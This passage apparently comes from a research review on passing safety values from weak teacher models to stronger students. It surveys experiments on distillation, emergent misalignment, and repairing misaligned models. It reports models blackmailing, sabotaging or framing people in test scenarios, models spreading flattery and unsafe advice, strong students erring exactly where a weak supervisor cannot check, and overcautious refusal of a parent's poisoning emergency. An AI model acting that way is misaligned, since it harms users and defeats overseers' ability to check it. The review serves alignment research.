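Student-written answers made every model much safer and lowered reasoning scores by at most one point. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 7%. The gain in safety can't all come from who wrote the text, because SafeChain's teacher received no instruction to refuse. The reasoning scores are more relevant here, and on those the advantage of student-written answers disappears in the largest student. In one case, the 8B model in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, 1,000 selected teacher answers produced greater safety but lower reasoning scores than student-written answers did.

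Lee and colleagues also tested a weaker teacher, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (53.8% average on the reasoning tests) to write safety answers for Qwen3-1.7B (64.9%), which belongs to a different family. The student's reasoning average fell by 22.6 points to about 42%, about twice the initial gap between the models (a transfer fraction of 2.0). Because the student ended well below its teacher, copying the teacher's level of skill can't account for the whole loss. When the two models swapped roles, the weaker student became safer but also lost reasoning ability, even though its teacher was stronger.

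The instruction to refuse was essential. Without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed the filter. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time would be kept only 3% of the time, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time. The student therefore trained mostly on behavior it already had, and Qwen3-8B became no safer.

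In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) trained a student on text it wrote without a safety prompt, using a frozen copy of the student that had the prompt to score each token. On matched data, this preserved the balance of safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers from either the student or an outside teacher. The gains were largest in the smallest models, so a strong student may benefit less from the extra computation. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, a similar method scored slightly better than theirs on both safety and reasoning, but took 37 hours instead of 3.

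All of these methods rely on the student already being able to recognise harm and explain a refusal. They draw out a value the student has already learned about, and a weak teacher contributes only if its answers or judgements shape what the student writes.

### A procedure for a weak teacher and a strong student

These results suggest a sequence of steps for installing a weak model's values in a stronger one. Nobody has run the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps often comes from experiments with strong teachers.

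1. Collect the weak teacher's answers to prompts that bring out its values, and remove those that contain mistakes or contradict the values. *Tested in part.* Mixtral became much less toxic when Shimabucoro and colleagues trained it on the least toxic text from LLaMA2-7B, and filtering for correct answers made weak teachers' mathematics more useful. The need to remove even rare lapses in conduct is inferred from Baines and colleagues' results.

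2. Put several of the remaining answers in the student's prompt, and have the student write the training answers. *Tested for a manner of speaking, but not successfully for values.* Somerstep and colleagues passed a pirate persona from weak models to GPT-3.5 this way with little or no loss of content. When they asked a strong model to infer values from faulty biographies, it picked up bad ones, so a written statement of the intended values should accompany the examples. That addition is inferred, as is the expectation that the student's rewriting will weaken the value somewhat.

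3. Before any training, record the student's answers to generic prompts, and mix them with the value examples from the start. *Inferred.* The successful replay experiment used Claude as the teacher. The nearest test with weak teachers, also by Somerstep and colleagues, paired every weak answer with one of the student's own and preserved content but lost much of the persona. Those answers probably contradicted the persona directly, since a pirate talks like a pirate whatever the question. Replay should suit values that matter only in certain situations better than traits that show in every answer.

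4. Use a low learning rate. *Inferred.* This helped in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but no method they compared, including LoRA and averaging the old and new models, removed the trade-off completely.

5. If the student is still a base model, train it first on documents that describe the values, with a small penalty for drifting from its original predictions. *Inferred.* No study has used documents by a writer chosen for being weaker than the student.

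6. Do the value training late, or keep some value examples in all later training, and test the values again after each stage. *The need for this has been tested with a weak teacher, but the remedy is inferred.* Shang and colleagues' student learned its refusals from a weak teacher of its own size, then lost some of them after one pass of school mathematics.

7. Train two more copies of the student, one on its own answers and one on answers from a weak teacher with opposite values. *Inferred.* Tang and Yen showed that opposite teachers can separate inherited values from the effects of fine-tuning, but their teachers were stronger than their students. The tests should cover choices between harm and a goal, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and difficult reasoning problems, including how often each student fails to give any answer.

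## What a weaker model can and cannot teach about values

Those steps are worth taking only if a weak model's values are worth having in a stronger one. The argument for weak teachers is that a small, well-tested model could set the aims of one too capable for developers to check directly, while the student keeps its own skill. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the hoped-for outcome, in which a strong student extends its weak teacher's aim to areas that only the student knows. For example, if the teacher refuses to help make the few poisons it recognises, the student would refuse to help make any poison it knows.

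Replay can protect much of the student's skill, but the argument has other premises:

- A model can pass on a value without passing on its poor judgement in hard cases.
- The student will apply the value in situations that the training text never covered.
- A good teacher can change a student that starts with bad values.
- The teacher's faults stay behind, or appear where someone can notice them.

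### The same value with different judgement

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old may have swallowed some paracetamol tablets, and asks how many would be dangerous. A weak model treats the question as a possible sign of a planned poisoning and refuses. A model with better judgement recognises an emergency, tells the parent to call a poison centre at once, and warns that the child may seem well for hours.

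The two models may still hold the same value. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking means harm, *B* the benefit of answering an honest request and *H* the damage done by answering a malicious one. Answering is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which means

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If both models treat the damage as five times as important as the benefit, both should answer whenever *p* is below about 17%. The weak model puts *p* at 40% and refuses, while the strong one puts it at 2% and answers.

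If the strong model, after training on the weak model's refusal, still believes the request is 98% likely to be honest, it can justify refusing only with a limit below 2%, which requires *H* to be more than 49 times *B*. The student would then give harm almost ten times as much weight as its teacher does. Alternatively, the student could weigh harm as its teacher does but learn to suspect worried parents of being poisoners. The developer wanted neither result, but a test that counted only refusals would record both as successful transfer.

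Defenders of weak teachers can reply that developers could train only on requests the weak model handles well and trust the student to work out the hard cases. They can also suggest having the teacher write down its reasons. If the refusal explains that the model won't help anyone poison a child, a student with better judgement can see that the same principle favours helping this parent. There is some evidence for this in Kim and Kim, where student models distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones much better when their training answers gave only reasons, although the teacher was the stronger model.

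### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to train Claude Sonnet 4 on text that explains the reasons for good behavior. In their fictional scenarios, the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant avoided such actions. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets but explained its ethical reasoning more fully in the second.

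The other training set, "difficult advice", looked quite different. Here a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

| Training text | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

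Training on the advice improved results on the test as much as training on 28 times as many tokens of text resembling the test. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit. The audit matters more for values because a model can learn to behave well in only one kind of scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

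Good reasons were hard to produce. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misaligned actions rose to 19%, nearly the rate of the untrained model, even though Claude had already been instructed to answer in line with the constitution. A weak teacher that chooses the right action but explains it poorly might therefore teach very little.

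Selecting good examples also takes judgement. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, and this worked even less well than keeping every transcript in which the assistant behaved well. They believe that the preference model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. A developer who relied on a weak model to select its own best answers would have the same problem.

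Kutasov and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write the advice instead of the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to misaligned actions. This favours weaker teachers, since a more capable model can be a less suitable teacher of values. But the student was also Sonnet 4, so the experiment did not test a weaker teacher with a stronger student.

### A reason, or just a sentence?

De la Fuente and Conmy looked for the same effect in a much simpler behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with boxed answers, then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas and technical instructions. After training on the examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its non-mathematical answers. When every training answer began with the statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

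The student still reached 97.4% when the boxed answers were left out of the loss, so it did not need to be trained on the behaviour itself. Once the model has written that it always boxes its answer, it tends to continue in line with that statement. Putting the statement at the start of its answer had a similar effect, and the rule also generalised when the statement appeared later in the answer.

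A control makes this harder to interpret. De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", and the student still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics. This unrelated sentence produced 62% of the gain from stating the rule. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%, and the researchers have no explanation. The content of the reason clearly adds something, since no filler came close to 94.5%, but researchers should test an irrelevant sentence of the same length before crediting a reason with improving a student's behaviour.

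Boxing every answer also takes no judgement. The animal-welfare experiment comes closer to testing a value, because the student had to recognise when animals were relevant. Qwen3.5-4B showed more concern for animals after training on recommendations justified by animal suffering than after training on the same recommendations justified by practical reasons. It didn't bring animals into its answers about programming. The results for self-preservation pointed the same way, but the comparison answers there also argued for keeping the system running, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of the reason.

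The stronger GPT-4.1 supplied the reasons for both traits. Whether a weak model's reasons would work as well is an open question, but there is a fair case that they would. It takes little skill to write that animals can suffer or that nobody should poison a child. Applying such reasons to an unfamiliar case takes much more skill, but the stronger student could do that part.

### How far a trait spreads

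Examples without reasons can also change behaviour in new situations. Researchers know this best from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers about one subject starts behaving badly on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the amount of spread follows a pattern. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families, to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. They then compared how often each model did so in the training subject, *p*_train, and in a new one, *p*_new:

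$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}})$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β and the intercept α depend on the two subjects. With invented values of β = 0.6 and α = −0.5, a model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the training subject would do so 31% of the time in the new one, and a rate of 90% in the training subject would become 61%.

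For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted to all five models explained at least 90% of the variation. The lines predicted less well for a model left out of the fit, with a median share explained of 94% for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo was sometimes an exception. For example, after training on extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

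Flattery spread almost completely, appearing at about the same rate in new subjects as in the training subject. Unsafe advice spread less. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly changed spread and learning together, so less spread came with weaker learning in the training subject. The choice of layers to update made more difference for unsafe advice. Updating only the last three layers led to less spread for the same amount of learning in the training subject than updating only the first three. This choice made little difference to flattery.

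If good traits spread in a similar way, a developer could measure how strongly a student has learned a value in one subject and estimate its strength in others. If the teacher conveyed the value only weakly, the student would show it even more weakly in other subjects. Training the early layers might help the value spread, but it might also spread the teacher's bad habits. These are guesses, because Mukherjee and colleagues tested two undesirable traits and did not compare weaker and stronger teachers. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* offers some evidence that good traits can spread too. It reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its traits, and then on chats displaying them, made those traits persist in new situations.

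A situation can be new in its task as well as its subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) varied the subject (medicine, finance or sport) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily between subjects when the task stayed the same. It spread less well between tasks, although it spread readily between advice and tutoring. A developer who teaches a value through medical advice alone might therefore find it in financial advice but hardly at all in summaries. More encouragingly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice changed how the model acted when it was using tools by itself. Their advice explained its principles, which may be why the training affected such a different task.

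### Correcting a student that has gone wrong

Askin and colleagues also tested whether a good teacher can repair a misaligned student. They trained ordinary chat models, each on 4,100 harmful answers for one subject and task, and used the original version of each model as the teacher. The teacher answered 240 general prompts five times each, and the student learned to match its token probabilities on those answers. In a harder version, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on harmful answers from the student's earlier training.

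The table shows how often the student's answers were misaligned but coherent, in percent, as judged by another model.

| Student | Before | After, on the teacher's answers | After, on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Plain SFT on the good teacher's answers also brought misaligned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B students close to the original models' level. Misaligned teachers were less effective. When one taught a copy of the original model, the student always ended up less misaligned than its teacher.

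| Model | Misaligned teacher | Student, SFT | Student, teacher's probabilities on its own answers | Student, teacher's scores on the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

With SFT, Llama's transfer fraction was at most 0.57, compared with almost 1 for correction by a good teacher. But the good teacher had the same size and base model as the student, and was in fact the student before its misaligned training. The student was returning to a state it had left after one pass through 4,100 examples, so the difference doesn't show that good values are easier to pass on than bad ones. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain why they went back so easily.

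The two directions also differed in their training text. Askin and colleagues removed visibly misaligned answers from the bad teachers' text but left the good teachers' text unfiltered. This filtering probably weakened the bad teachers' effect on students trained on teacher-written text. Filtering seems to matter less when the students write the text, since similar filtering of their own answers made almost no difference to how misaligned they became.

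A defender can reply that the correction doesn't depend on a shared base. In a separate test, Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned Qwen2.5-14B models on good answers from their own dataset, generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger and unrelated model. Good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whatever the bad training had been about. A new strong model's pretraining will also usually have included a lot of text about honesty and kindness, so restoring a disposition it already has in some form may be realistic. The reply works better for common values than for unusual ones the student may never have held, such as a particular way of weighing animal suffering against human convenience.

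The choice of prompts also limits what a teacher can pass on. Misaligned Llama-3.1-8B teachers gave bad answers 83.3% of the time. Their students did so 57.6% of the time after SFT on answers to general prompts, but only 25.6% of the time after SFT on more than six times as many answers to mathematics problems. The original model's rate was 6.7%. A mathematics problem leaves little room for a value to affect the answer, so a weak teacher needs prompts where the value in question does affect it.

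### Faults in the same text

Training on a trusted model's text may also pass on that model's faults. Google DeepMind identified three "hereditary traits" that Gemini had after SFT alone and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Deleting the training answers that showed the trait often worked surprisingly poorly. Similarly, in Askin and colleagues' SFT experiment, the students of bad teachers became misaligned even though a judge had removed the visibly bad answers.

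Defenders have a reason to choose a small, well-studied teacher, because its developers know its faults and can test the student for each of them. This helps only with faults that the teacher displays. A model too weak to write working malware has never had the chance to misuse that skill, so its developers learn little from years of testing about how its values would apply there. The student may be able to write malware, but the teacher's text gives it no guidance about using that skill.

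### Where the teacher doesn't know

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to measure what strong students do in areas their teachers don't understand. The weak teacher learned from human judgements which of two chatbot answers was more harmless, then labelled new pairs for a stronger student. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B, and a second experiment added Mistral-7B. Some students received only this training, while others were also given a conflicting aim, through either 4,000 examples that rewarded helpfulness or an extra reward for preferring the harmful answer.

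The conflict made students get some pairs wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these new errors that involved pairs on which a strong model trained on correct labels was confident and the weak teacher was not, with 75% as the cut-off for confidence. In the first experiment, the share was around 20% or more in every case, and it exceeded 50% in some cases where the smallest GPT-2 was the teacher. It grew with the gap in capability. Some of this growth is expected, because a stronger model is confident about more pairs on which the teacher is not. But with the largest GPT-2 as teacher, these pairs' share of the new errors grew faster than their share of all pairs.

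Yang and colleagues call this deception. The word suggests an intention that the experiments don't show, and in one version the loss alone could produce the pattern. Let *w* be the teacher's probability that the harmless answer is better and *m* the student's. When *m* is below 0.5, the extra reward for harmful choices applies, and the slope of the loss with respect to the student's raw score is

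$$(m - w) + 0.5\,m$$

The slope is zero at *m* = *w*/1.5, which is below 0.5 whenever *w* is below 0.75. So once the student leans towards the harmful answer, it can keep doing so during training if the teacher is less than 75% confident, but training moves it back if the teacher is more confident. The same 75% cut-off defines what the teacher knows. A student could therefore make its errors exactly where the teacher lacks knowledge, even if it cannot tell what the teacher knows.

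This can't explain the second experiment, in which the teacher supplied only its choice and not its confidence. The problem remained even when Yang and colleagues kept only the labels that were correct and confident, so wrong labels alone don't explain it, although an unsure teacher produces more of them. Such a filter also removes all harmlessness training in the areas the teacher doesn't know, leaving nothing there to counter the helpfulness examples. A developer who drops every hard case from a weak teacher's text could cause the same problem.

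The evidence is ambiguous when there is no conflicting goal. Students still made more errors of this kind as the gap between teacher and student grew, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they may simply have copied the weak teacher's mistakes. One could therefore try teaching the value without a conflicting goal, but that is hard to do for an assistant, which has to be both helpful and harmless. Adding a model of intermediate strength between teacher and student helped somewhat, probably because it knew some of what the weak teacher didn't, but many of the errors remained.

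### Confident errors and how the student was trained

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, examined a similar risk with Llama models and two sets of human preferences about harmlessness. They start from a limit on how wrong a student can be. Let *R*_w and *R*_s be the average squared errors of the weak and strong models, and *M* the average squared difference between the two models' scores. Then

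$$\sqrt{R_s} \le \sqrt{R_w} + \sqrt{M}$$

If *R*_w is 0.04 and *M* is 0.01, *R*_s can be at most 0.09. The bound thus allows the student to do more than twice as badly as its teacher. They then split *M* into parts:

$$M = (\text{difference in average score})^2 + \text{Var}_s + \text{Var}_w - 2\,\text{Cov}$$

Var_s and Var_w measure the spread of each model's scores, and Cov measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together. None of these terms shows where the student's errors occur, so Osooli and colleagues also counted the student's confident errors on pairs where the weak model was unsure. The table gives these as a percentage of all the student's errors.

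| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | SFT | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT | Reinforcement learning | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 7.3 |

Among the parts of *M* compared, the spread of the strong model's scores was the best warning sign of these confident errors, with a rank correlation of 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme case. This relationship needs further testing because the comparison covers only eight combinations of training method and dataset. It also doesn't always hold. On HH-RLHF, the combination with the most confident errors did not have the widest spread.

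The best evidence here in favour of weak teachers is that when the strong model learned by SFT, confident errors in the teacher's blind spots never exceeded 4% of its mistakes. This may be because SFT gives the student a fixed set of answers to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing it towards whatever a flawed reward model scores highly. But the weak models in this study only chose between answers already in the datasets, and the students trained on the chosen ones. A weak model that writes the answers itself can also put its misunderstandings into the text.
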